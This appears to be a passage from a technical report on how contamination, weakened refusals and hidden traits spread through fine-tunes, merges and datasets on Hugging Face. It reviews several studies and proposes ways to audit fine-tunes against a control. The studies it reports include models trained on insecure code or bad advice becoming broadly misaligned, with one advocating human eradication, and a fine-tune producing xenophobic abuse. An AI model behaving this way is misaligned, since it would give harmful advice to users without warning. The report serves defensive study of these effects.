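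Flagging could fail if a model was removed first. Marcoroni's makers took it off the Hub while staff were still investigating it, so staff marked its results as deleted instead of flagging them. Its descendants stayed on the leaderboard with no flagged ancestor to draw attention to them. *Flagging models with incorrect tags* lists 13 models that lacked a "merge" label, at least five of which descended from Marcoroni, including Turdus.

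Staff also had no practical way to test every model. The detection method needed each model's probabilities, which the leaderboard had not saved. It also needed a suitable reference model, and choosing one required knowing the tested model's ancestry. Staff relied instead on user reports, which were hard to search. One new user could post only once a day and could not report all the models they had found.

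Staff kept the list of flagged models by hand. In *flag model*, Habib added GML-Mistral-merged-v1 with spaces around the slash in its name, which the neighbouring entries don't have. If the leaderboard's software matched names exactly, this flag had no effect.

The maker of WestLake-7B-v2 declined to describe its training data, calling it proprietary, and another account published models with blank default model cards. Users suspected contamination in both cases but lacked the information to trace it. Hugging Face had started to require a model card and a licence label for leaderboard submissions, but had no good way to make developers declare their models' parents or training data. It later rebuilt the leaderboard around harder tests, according to the news article *Challenging Human-Level Models*.

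### Test questions in the 2026 dataset graph

The Mistral episode was about the ancestry of models. In April 2026, Li and colleagues published a much larger map of the ancestry of datasets. They started from 83 popular text datasets used for fine-tuning, including QwQ-LongCoT-130K and several Magpie sets, and traced each one backwards:

1. A program confirms that the dataset is on the Hub and finds its release date.
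2. Software agents built on language models read its documentation and collect the papers, code repositories and blog posts it links to.
3. Other agents pick out the datasets that went into it, ignoring any that the text mentions only as tests or comparisons. For each source, they record how the new dataset used it, the supporting evidence and a level of confidence.
4. Another agent combines the findings, matches informal names to Hub identifiers and removes impossible links, such as a source newer than the dataset supposedly made from it. People check the low-confidence findings.
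5. The program repeats these steps for every source until it reaches a dataset with no known sources or one released before 2020.

The resulting graph has 430 datasets and 971 links. Mathematics datasets have an average of 2.92 generations of sources, compared with 1.05 for general datasets, because developers keep refining the same few collections of problems.

Some datasets include the same source twice, apparently without their makers noticing. Li and colleagues searched for exact repeats of whole examples, including the answers, and found that in 17 of the 83 datasets, more than 1% of the examples were redundant. The rate was 46.48% in open-instruct-v1, which includes the self_instruct dataset both directly and through Alpaca. It was 5.30% in Fast-Math-R1-SFT, because its makers combined one dataset with a larger one that already contained it. A developer who mixes sources to dilute any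 one teacher's influence could give that teacher extra weight this way.

The graph also helped the team find contamination in 19 datasets, across five tests. They compared the test questions with the training data and counted exact matches, so reworded questions would not appear in these figures:

| Test | Dataset | Share of the test's questions found | Route into the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | DeepScaleR-Preview | 79.48% | Direct |
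| Omni-MATH | Big-Math-RL-Verified | 57.97% | Direct |
| Omni-MATH | Caco-1.3M | 37.95% | Through both datasets above |
| TheoremQA | Open-Platypus | 70.59% | Direct |
| TheoremQA | OpenHermes-2.5 | 62.33% | Through Open-Platypus |
| TheoremQA | AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | 46.43% | Through OpenHermes-2.5 |
| TheoremQA | OpenThoughts2-1M | 8.89% | Through MathInstruct |

Caco-1.3M is the clearest accidental case. It inherited 1,672 of the 4,406 questions in Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, from two datasets that contained Omni-MATH. Its makers never added Omni-MATH themselves. If each inherited question appears once, they make up about 0.13% of Caco's 1.3 million examples, and someone who read 100 examples at random would have about a 12% chance of seeing one.

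Contamination can also shrink along a chain, as it does with TheoremQA. Open-Platypus contains 564 of the test's questions, OpenHermes-2.5 has 498 and AM-Thinking has 371. A copied question carries over only if the next developer keeps the example that contains it.

Li and colleagues give measured contamination rates for 15 datasets. They list others, such as LIMO and DeepMath-103K, only as descendants of contaminated sources. As with the Mistral merges, descent helps identify which datasets to check but doesn't show how much contamination they inherited. The method also depends entirely on what dataset makers disclose, so it can't find undisclosed sources.

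### How far the comparison with behavioural traits holds

These cases show that an unwanted property can spread widely through the Hub by accident, and that developers can reuse affected models faster than others can stop the spread. Merging matters most for behavioural traits, because a developer who merges a model takes on some of everything its weights encode. A model that became popular through an inflated score could also spread an unrelated disposition. Nobody tested the Mistral merges for this. One user complained that fine-tunes of SLERP merges were unusually stubborn and contradicted themselves in stories, but the evidence was a private, partly subjective test.

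The speed at which contamination spread is a poor guide to how fast a trait such as flattery would spread, because contamination directly raised the score people used to choose models, while flattery would do little for a model's results in mathematics or science. Such a trait would also be harder to find, because there is no list of 817 sentences to search for.

Contamination and behavioural traits also spread differently through datasets. Developers often keep the questions in an old dataset and have a new model write the answers. Any test questions remain unchanged, but most of the previous model's habits disappear with its answers and are replaced by the new model's. A link in Li and colleagues' graph can therefore indicate shared contamination without a shared behavioural trait. Two datasets can also inherit a flaw from the same model yet appear unrelated, because the graph has no entries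 for the models that wrote the answers.

Copied questions and inherited weights can account for every step in the two Mistral chains, and Li and colleagues found contamination by matching identical text. None of this shows that hidden signals passed between the models. Subliminal learning needs neither copied text nor a merge, so matching text and tracing merges would not detect it.

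## Fine-tunes whose safety behaviour differs from their base

A change in a model's safety behaviour could hurt the people who use it. Some public fine-tunes respond to harmful requests differently from their base models. There is much less evidence that any has become misaligned by accident.

Losing refusals and becoming misaligned are separate problems. A model without refusals helps when someone asks for something dangerous. Some developers want this and advertise it on the model card, so anyone who uses text from such a model has been warned. A misaligned model may give harmful advice unprompted, such as suggesting violence to someone who wants to earn money quickly. If the developer doesn't know about this behaviour, they can't disclose it on the model card.

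### From 2,688 derivatives to 14 tested models

In a November 2026 study, Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited public fine-tunes of small models, mainly to test a patch that strengthens refusals. They selected the models in several steps:

1. In January 2026 they ranked the Hub's recent text models with 1 to 2 billion weights by how many fine-tunes each had. The top four were Llama-3.2-1B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-1.7B.
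2. They collected 2,688 models whose tags declared them fine-tunes or adapters of these four.
3. A keyword filter for terms about fine-tuning and safety kept 1,298 of them.
4. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read the cards and answered four yes-or-no questions about each. Does the card document the task, the training method, the dataset, and any safety-related aims or measures? It answered yes for 1,067, 1,060, 362 and 147 cards respectively.
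5. From the better-documented cards, Han and Takahashi picked a varied set by hand. They kept only the Llama and Qwen families, with nine and five models.

Three of the 14 models are reference models from Meta and Qwen, and the other 11 are fine-tunes by other developers. Han and Takahashi deliberately included some unsafe fine-tunes and warn that the panel is not a random sample, so their results don't show how common safety loss is among fine-tunes on the Hub.

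### How safety changed in the tested models

Each model answered prompts from 15 public benchmarks, and three language models judged the answers by majority vote. The table gives the change in score from the family's official chat model, in percentage points. A negative number in the last column means the model refuses more harmless requests.

| Model | Purpose | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests |
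|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | | | |
| Pretrained model | None | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, with content-safety data | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Programming | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | Advertised removal of refusals | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
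| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step reasoning | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Training on harmful data | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard | Guarding other models | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using tools | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 |

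The model cards were a poor guide to these results. Aegis-SFT-DPO was trained on a content-safety dataset but did far worse than the model advertised for its lack of refusals. Sushi-Coder's card has no safety note, and the model lost 13.5 points. It also lost about 17 points on general knowledge and reasoning, so it may simply be damaged.

Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama models, but fine-tuning probably caused little of it. Their average includes the pretrained model, which never had the official chat training, and two fine-tunes, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, whose developers most likely started from that pretrained model. In the layer Han and Takahashi compared, all three differ from the official chat model by the same 18.3%, while no other Llama fine-tune differs by more than 3.8%. The other five Llama fine-tunes lost an average of only 0.9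 points.

The scores are also noisy. All three judges agreed on only 22% of the 275,966 answers checked. Every model ran with a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, which may explain why the model without refusals scored so close to its parent. People who download these models may not use such a prompt.

### How harmless data can weaken refusals

A developer can weaken a model's refusals without using any harmful examples. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests:

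| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| 100 examples, LoRA adapter | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 57.9% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA adapter | 44.8% | 9.1% |

Fine-tuning with adapters preserved refusals at first, but much less so for Llama as the dataset grew. Hidden signals showed almost the reverse pattern, passing more easily through adapters than through full fine-tuning.

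Guo and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers no longer produce a refusal. When they copied the final layer's activations from a safety-trained Llama into its fine-tuned copy, 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing returned. They also tested whether a few examples that conflict with safety training cause the loss. Llama still complied with 52.7% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least. Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance down to zero after this training.

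The full fine-tuning also lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Llama's score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, a drop a developer could notice without running a safety test. Qwen's fell less, from 74.3% to 69.7%.

As with the drifting animal preferences, a student that refuses less after training on another model's text has not necessarily copied its teacher.

### How much the scores vary by chance

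In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada measured how much small changes in the setup affect such results. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Alpaca and on Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions, using adapters and five random seeds, which set the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. They gave each model 440 unsafe instructions and counted how many it carried out.

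Harmful compliance rose in every case, but by varying amounts. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, Llama carried out between 73% and 82% of the harmful instructions, depending on the random seed. A single model could also give opposite answers to the same prompt. When asked to insult Asian students, one Llama fine-tune rebuked the user on one attempt and produced xenophobic abuse on another.

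Changing only the seed produced a gap of nine points, which is larger than eight of the 12 changes in resistance to harmful requests in Han and Takahashi's table. The two studies used different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of those changes are too small to interpret from one copy of each model.

Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. This raised harmful compliance far less than training on the original answers did, so the damage came mostly from unfamiliar content or formatting rather than from the fine-tuning process itself.

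It is unclear whether these models had learned refusals in chat training before they were fine-tuned. Fraser and colleagues describe both as instruction-tuned, but the Hub addresses they give are for the pretrained versions. If they used those, the experiment shows models becoming more willing to follow harmful instructions rather than losing refusals they had learned.

### Broad misalignment from narrow training

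Narrow training can also cause broad misalignment, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, GPT-4o produced answers advocating human eradication after it was trained on insecure code. The same effect occurred in the insecure-code teacher of the number-sequence experiments.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, looked for the effect in eight open models. They trained an adapter for each model on each of 13 datasets, covering such things as insecure code and incorrect financial advice. They then tested eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before training and *r*′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

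Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives Δ = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, or half of the possible increase. The table averages the shifts over behaviours and datasets:

| Model | Average shift | Change in refusal rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +2.5 |
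| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.0 |

For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls barely shifted, so the bad answers were responsible for the larger shifts in the other models. Both Gemma 3 models refused slightly more often after training even as their other behaviour worsened, so a test of refusals alone could have missed the problem. Han and Takahashi's safety tests mostly measure refusal or compliance and therefore can't rule out misalignment in the public fine-tunes.

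Some of the measured shift may have other causes. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, and a less capable model gives more wrong answers. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run. Qwen3.8-27B may have resisted because the adapter left an important part of its unusual architecture untouched, in which case full fine-tuning could affect it more.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found the effect to be much rarer. The study trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with controls trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became broadly misaligned with both random seeds, and three more did so with only one seed. Larger models were more susceptible in this study, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size.

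The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Domingues and colleagues also asked their models the eight open-ended questions from the original experiment, and the models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00. The larger shifts they found came from other datasets and from questions that tested for particular behaviours. Training on bad advice may be more dangerous than training on insecure code for the small models that most developers fine-tune.

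Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment appeared late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and was still no more misaligned than its control. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow task, but found no strong run that learned it equally well and stayed better aligned.

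A developer could accidentally repeat these experiments, for instance by fine-tuning on insecure code or a model's bad financial advice without checking it. The resulting model might pass on its misalignment through unrelated text, as the GPT-4.1 teacher did. But these researchers all trained their own misaligned models, so their results don't show that anyone has published one unknowingly.

### Whether altered models have written training data

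Han and Takahashi list the datasets they used to train their models, but did not track what the models later wrote. None of the dataset names indicates that a model without refusals generated the data, though names often don't show who or what generated it. One of Sushi-Coder's datasets has "claude-4.5-opus" in its title, which points to a closed model.

The closest case in their records is a public dataset called sft-harm-data. The account that hosts it fine-tuned both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on it, and both fine-tunes behaved worse than the official chat versions. Averaged over all four groups of tests, the Qwen model scored 6.1 points lower and the Llama model 17.5 points lower. The records don't show who or what wrote the dataset's answers.

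None of these studies documents a case where a model with weakened refusals generated a public dataset that other developers then trained on. They did not search for such cases, so whether this has happened is still an open question.

### Predicting behaviour before training

Developers would ideally find a bad trait in a dataset before training on it. In February 2026, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, proposed a method that needs no training:

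1. The untrained student reads each example in the dataset. At every layer *l*, the program records the activations at the last token.
2. The program averages these over all the examples to get a vector **h**ₗ, a summary of the dataset as this model represents it.
3. The student answers test questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" while the program adds the vector to its activations **a**ₗ:

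   **a**ₗ → **a**ₗ + α**h**ₗ

4. If the student names the panda more often than before, the method predicts that training on the data will increase its preference for pandas.

The number α sets the strength of the push. The idea resembles the steering-vector explanation of subliminal learning, but the vector comes from the dataset alone, not from comparing text that has the trait with text that doesn't.

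Wang and colleagues tested the method on datasets that carried a preference even though people and language models had removed anything that appeared related to it. A keyword search and GPT-4o both failed to flag the data. The results for Qwen3-14B were mixed:

| Preference in the data | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
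| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method's predictions were close for pandas and the United Kingdom. For Reagan, it predicted the right direction but badly underestimated the size of the change. For New York, it predicted a rise, but there was a collapse.

The New York result looks less like a failure when compared with a control student. Training the control on normal data, without the preference, lowered its rate of naming New York even further, to 0.8%. Fine-tuning apparently caused the drop, and the student trained on biased data named New York 2.6 percentage points more often than the control. The method may have detected a real signal in the data while missing the much larger effect of training.

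The method's safety predictions are less convincing. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of test prompts before training. For training on harmless instructions with no safety content, the method predicted that this rate would rise to 52.10%, but it rose to 44.85%. For a similar dataset that discussed safety, the method predicted 47.25%, and the actual rate was 41.85%. Subtracting that dataset's vector from the activations instead of adding it gave 48.00%. Since the model became less safe in both directions, the 47.25% prediction is weak evidence about the data.

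The choice of α is another weakness. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer who doesn't yet know the outcome couldn't choose α this way, and with Qwen3-14B a value of 3 or more could make the answers nonsensical.

The method took about 450 seconds on the panda data, compared with 2,519 for training, and could predict the direction of the Reagan change from only four examples. But every example in the Reagan dataset came from the biased source, and Wang and colleagues did not test mixtures of biased and normal data, which are common on the Hub. The method also reveals only the traits a developer thinks to ask about.

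### Checks against a control student

For now, a developer who wants to know what borrowed text does to a model has to train on it and compare the result with a control. The experiments above suggest a practical procedure:

1. Keep the prompts from the borrowed dataset and have a trusted model write new answers. Train the student on the borrowed answers and the control on the new ones, starting from the same weights with the same settings.
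2. Repeat both runs with several seeds, and sample several answers to each test question.
3. Test refusals of harmful requests and acceptance of harmless ones. Separately, ask ordinary questions that would reveal deception, flattery or harmful advice. *SafeTune* (2026), a library for auditing fine-tunes, uses several safety benchmarks because a single one is unreliable.
4. Measure general ability as well, since a damaged model can look misaligned.
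5. Run the tests with the default system prompt and without it, because a trait may appear only in one case.
6. Save copies during training, so that if the student gets worse than the control only near the end, an earlier copy may still be usable.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that five students comply with 41% to 50% of harmful requests and five controls with 38% to 47%. The ranges overlap so much that the borrowed answers may have had no effect. If the controls had complied with 10% to 15%, something in those answers would almost certainly have caused the difference.

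The cause might still not be a trait of the teacher. Fraser and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers does much less damage than training it on unfamiliar ones, so a control trained on the base model's answers could stay safer because the text is familiar. A second control, trained on answers from another fine-tune of the same base that has passed the same tests, would help separate the two explanations. If this control becomes as unsafe as the student, unfamiliar text is the more likely cause, while if it stays safe, a trait of the teacher becomes a more likely explanation than before.

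## The Hugging Face record: what two million model entries disclose

A developer who finds a bad trait in a model needs to know where its weights and training text came from. The first place to look is the model's page on the Hub, but uploaders fill in that page voluntarily, and Hugging Face's online course describes a model card as helpful but not required. In snapshots of about two to three million models, researchers found that many uploaders name the model they started from, but far fewer name their training data. The Hub also has no standard place to record which model wrote a dataset.

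### Family trees of 1.86 million models

For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the metadata of all 1.86 million models then on the Hub and the text of every available model card. They built family trees from the tags that record each model's parent. A fine-tune's tag consists of `base_model:finetune:` followed by the parent's identifier, so a program can draw an arrow from parent to child. Similar tags identify the parents of adapters, quantized copies and merges. Without merges, every model has at most one parent, and the arrows form separate trees.

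One of these trees starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models. The base model has 18 children, 13 of them quantized copies and five fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes have children, but the tree spans five generations.

Most lines of fine-tuning are shorter than that. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune. Their counts of longer chains imply that about 21% of those fine-tunes also had a recorded grandparent and about 6% a great-grandparent. Some models were nearly 40 generations from the root of their tree, counting every kind of derivative and following only the first parent listed for each merge. That is about twice the 20 rounds of retraining that Roe and colleagues tested, although many of the steps may have involved no training.

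The real families are probably larger and deeper, because the trees contain only the links that uploaders recorded. A fine-tune with a blank `base_model` field looks like the start of a new family, and its descendants are assigned to that family instead of the original one. Even occasional omissions would break many long chains. If uploaders left out one parent in ten at random (a hypothetical rate), only about 35% of ten-step chains would be complete (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

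The trees also place different sizes of a model, such as Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, in separate families. Laufer and colleagues list this as a limitation, but it is useful for studying hidden signals because each size usually has separately trained weights.

### Why siblings resemble each other more than their parent

Laufer and colleagues borrow terms from biology and call the entries in a model's metadata its traits. The main ones are its licence, the languages it supports and its task, such as text generation. People or software entered these labels, which don't describe how the model behaves.

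To compare two models, the team turned each one's metadata into a list of numbers, one for each common term. Each number is the term's count multiplied by a weight that is higher for rarer terms. The similarity of two models is the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 when the terms appear in the same proportions and 0 when the models share none of them.

Members of the same family were much more alike than models picked at random, and siblings were usually more alike than a parent and child. If changes were random, a child would resemble its parent more than its sibling. Suppose each child independently changes a tenth of its parent's entries. Each child then matches its parent on 90% of entries, but two siblings match on only about 81%, because each has its own changes. Siblings can be more alike than a parent and child only if they tend to change the same entries in the same way.

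Some of this similarity may come from how the Hub stores the data. Siblings by definition share a tag naming their parent, and the parent doesn't have that tag. Training software is another likely cause, because developers who use the same library may upload cards with the same automatically generated text.

The finding describes metadata, so it is not evidence that behaviour spreads between sibling fine-tunes. Two siblings can have identical metadata even if only one flatters users, and metadata can change while behaviour stays the same. For example, Laufer and colleagues found that fine-tunes tend to list fewer languages than their parents, often only English, but a developer who deletes "Chinese" from the model card has not necessarily made the model worse at Chinese.

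### Shorter cards further down the tree

A derivative's model card is on average about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's, or roughly half as long. About 30% of derivatives' cards contain "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appear on the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not merges and quantized copies, which suggests that the training software writes them.

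A short model card with a template that fills in `base_model` correctly is more useful for tracing lineage than a long description of what the model is for. Software can record which weights the developer loaded, but if the training text came from a local file, it cannot determine which model wrote that text.

Overall, 67% of the models had a card. Nearly all models with a recorded relative had a card, but many of the others did not. This is partly because the parent's name is normally stored in the card, so a model without a card usually can't have a recorded parent.

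### How many uploaders name a parent or a dataset

The best figures for the whole Hub come from a licence audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026). On 8 August 2025 the Hub had 1,922,385 models. Of these, 568,496 (29.6%) had a tag naming a base model and 136,890 (7.1%) had a tag naming a training dataset.

At most 7.1% of the models can therefore have had both tags. Jewitt and colleagues don't report how many did. If the tags were unrelated, the overlap would be about 2.1% of all models, or 40,000. The real figure is probably higher, because an uploader who fills in one field seems more likely to fill in the other, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm this.

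A field may be blank because it doesn't apply to the model. A model trained from random weights has no parent, and a quantized copy usually has no training data of its own. We don't know how many of the 1.9 million models were derivatives, so we can't calculate what share of derivatives have a named parent or conclude that 70% of uploaders conceal their base model.

A completed field can also be unusable. Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 different dataset names from models with at least one like and their ancestors. Many names were incomplete, often because the uploader had left out the account that hosts the dataset. After searching the Hub, the team could match only 10,193 of the 12,514 names to a dataset, which left nearly one in five unmatched.

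### What bills of materials add

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When someone finds a security flaw in one component, companies can search these lists to see which of their programs contain it. An AI bill of materials similarly lists a model's datasets, licence and documentation. A complete set of these lists would help trace traits, because a developer who found a problem in one dataset could search for every model trained on it.

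Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of such a list a program could fill in from the Hub. From a snapshot of 2,942,466 models they selected the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. A tool from OWASP, a software-security organisation, then generated a bill for each model and scored it out of 100. The score is

*P* × Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ

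For each category *i*, *p*ᵢ is the number of fields filled in, *n*ᵢ is the total number of fields and *w*ᵢ is the number of points available. The factor *P* lowers the score when important fields are missing.

The average score was 54.3, but this reveals little about lineage. Every bill got 20 points just for having the right file structure. Almost every bill also described the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

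Dataset information appeared in 38,542 bills, or 39.4%. None of the fields that Erfan and colleagues measured names the base model, although they had collected base-model information from the Hub. There is also no field for the model that generated a dataset. A bill could therefore get full marks for its dataset entry without identifying the student's base model or teacher.

The tool may have caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe because Hugging Face's guidance asks developers to include one on the model card. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about what uploaders wrote.

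### Whether popular models disclose more

The disclosure rate for training data ranges from 7% to 39%, depending on which models are counted:

| Snapshot | Models counted | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues, August 2025 | All 1,922,385 | A tag naming a training dataset | 7.1% |
| Jewitt and colleagues, August 2025 | 152,246 models with at least one like, and their ancestors | A link to a dataset the team could find | 26.2% |
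| Erfan and colleagues, 2026 | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | Dataset information in the generated bill | 39.4% |
| Erfan and colleagues, 2026 | The 82,591 text-generation models among them | Dataset information in the generated bill | 37.5% |

The last three percentages are calculated from the published counts.

Erfan and colleagues found dataset information for 38,542 models, which is 39.4% of those they examined but only 1.3% of their full snapshot. The 1.3% is not a disclosure rate, because they generated no bills for the other 2.8 million models in the snapshot.

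The 7.1% figure may no longer hold, because the 2026 snapshot has about a million more models than the one from August 2025. Studies also use different methods. Jewitt and colleagues quote a figure of about 14% from an earlier study, twice their own.

Popular models seem to disclose more. The best evidence is the first two rows of the table, which come from the same day. The comparison isn't exact, because under the team's definition a model also counts as linked when only its ancestor names a dataset. But the gap between 7.1% and 26.2% is wide, and the 2026 figures differ in the same direction.

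It is less clear why. Good documentation may attract users, or organisations with the staff to write it may also make better models. Among the models that Erfan and colleagues studied, 65% of those that linked to a research paper had dataset information, compared with 35% of those that didn't. This suggests part of the difference comes from who makes the model.

This is encouraging because popular models are the most likely to spread a trait, but six in ten models with over 100 downloads still had no dataset information.

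### The missing record of who wrote the data

The `datasets` field can lead a developer from a student to its dataset, but no standard field leads from there to the teacher.

Hugging Face's *Repository Cards*, the documentation for the Hub's Python library, lists the metadata fields that the library supports for datasets. The `language_creators` field describes where the text came from, and `annotations_creators` describes where any labels came from. Both accept the value "machine-generated", but neither records which machine produced the text or labels. Another field, `source_datasets`, records whether a dataset is original or extends an existing one. Hugging Face listed the same fields in early 2025.

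In the Heron example, the most that the maker of dataset D could enter in these fields is:

```
language_creators:
- machine-generated
source_datasets:
- original
```

This tells the next developer that a model wrote the arithmetic problems, but not that model A did.

The library lets users add their own fields, so D's maker could create one called `generated_by` and enter A's identifier. Anyone who opened the file would see it, but searching for all of A's datasets would work only if other makers used the same field name.

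Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* also suggests adding tags to a card for the software associated with the dataset, including distilabel, a tool for generating synthetic data. A distilabel tag is a good hint that a model wrote some of the text, but it doesn't identify which one, because the tool can work with many models.

The teacher's name, if it appears anywhere, is usually in one of these places:

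- **The dataset's title.** The Icelandic and Norwegian datasets mentioned earlier have "Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct" in their titles.
- **The text of its card.** A person can read this easily, but a program has to interpret it.
- **A column in the data.** One dataset from August 2026 lists the teacher beside each conversation. This is the most useful form, because it survives if someone copies the rows into another dataset and keeps the column.
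- **A paper or blog post.** QwQ-LongCoT-130K's creator explained in a post how QwQ had written the data.

All of these are easy to lose when developers combine or rename datasets. A model trained on the combined data could have a complete card that correctly lists its base model and dataset, but a reader still couldn't tell whether another fine-tune of the same base model had generated the data.

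### Llama licences as an indirect clue

A model's licence can sometimes reveal a teacher that the metadata omits. Developers commonly understand Meta's licences for Llama 3.1 and later versions to cover both models trained on Llama's output and models built from its weights. On this reading, anyone who distributes either kind of model must start its name with "Llama". Meta has changed its terms between versions, so a developer has to check the licence for the specific Llama model that generated the training data.

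If everyone followed this rule, a model's name would be a rough record of its data lineage. A Qwen fine-tune trained on Llama's answers would have "Llama" in its name, even though none of its weights came from Meta. But the name would not show whether the connection was through weights or data, and it might not identify the exact teacher.

We also can't assume that developers follow the rule, because licence terms are often not passed on. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licences differed in 15% of them. The changes tended to be from restrictive licences to permissive ones. For example, changes from Llama 3's licence to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, were more common than the reverse. Google's Gemma licence requires developers to pass on its terms with any derivative, but when it changed, it most often changed to Apache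 2.0 or MIT, which have no such requirement.

In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues looked for similar conflicts across 12,180 software projects and the 3,988 models and 708 datasets behind them. They counted a conflict when a licence allowed something that a component's licence did not, and found at least one in 52% of the supply chains. This was an automated comparison of licence terms, so it doesn't show that half of these projects broke the law. They reported 60 conflicts to the developers, who had confirmed 11 by the time of writing.

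Copyright notices name a dataset's owner, so they might offer another way to trace the dataset, but few datasets have a proper notice. When a dataset did have one, Jewitt and colleagues found that models trained on it usually left it out. Only 16 of the 58 dataset-to-model links they checked preserved the notice.

"Llama" in a model's name is therefore a reason to look for a Llama parent or teacher. Its absence tells us very little.

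### Tracing one model

Wang and colleagues give an example of how much a reader can learn from these records. The software project ML-Mamba uses the chat model `xiuyul/mamba-2.8b-zephyr`. Mamba is a type of language model with a different internal design from Llama and Qwen.

In the table below, "declared" links come from Wang and colleagues' example, which they built from Hub metadata. "Inferred" links are based on names or on other information about the datasets.

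| Step | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | `ultrachat_200k` and `ultrafeedback_binarized` | Declared |
| Immediate parent | `xiuyul/mamba-2.8b-ultrachat` | Inferred |
| Pretrained base model | A Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights | Inferred |
| Exact release of that base model | – | Unknown |
| Author of `ultrachat_200k` | ChatGPT | Inferred |
| Version of ChatGPT | – | Unknown |
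| Authors of `ultrafeedback_binarized` | Several models | Inferred |
| Author of each answer in it | – | Unknown |

The word "zephyr" suggests that this model's parent is `mamba-2.8b-ultrachat`, which the same account published. Hugging Face trained its Zephyr model first on UltraChat conversations and then on ranked answers from UltraFeedback, and `mamba-2.8b-ultrachat` looks like the result of the first stage. A reader could check this guess against the `base_model` field on the model card.

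The datasets' authorship is harder to establish. The name `ultrachat_200k` suggests that it contains about 200,000 of UltraChat's ChatGPT conversations. The "binarized" version of UltraFeedback presumably keeps two of the four models' answers to each prompt, one marked as better and one as worse, so the mix of models depends on which answers its maker kept.

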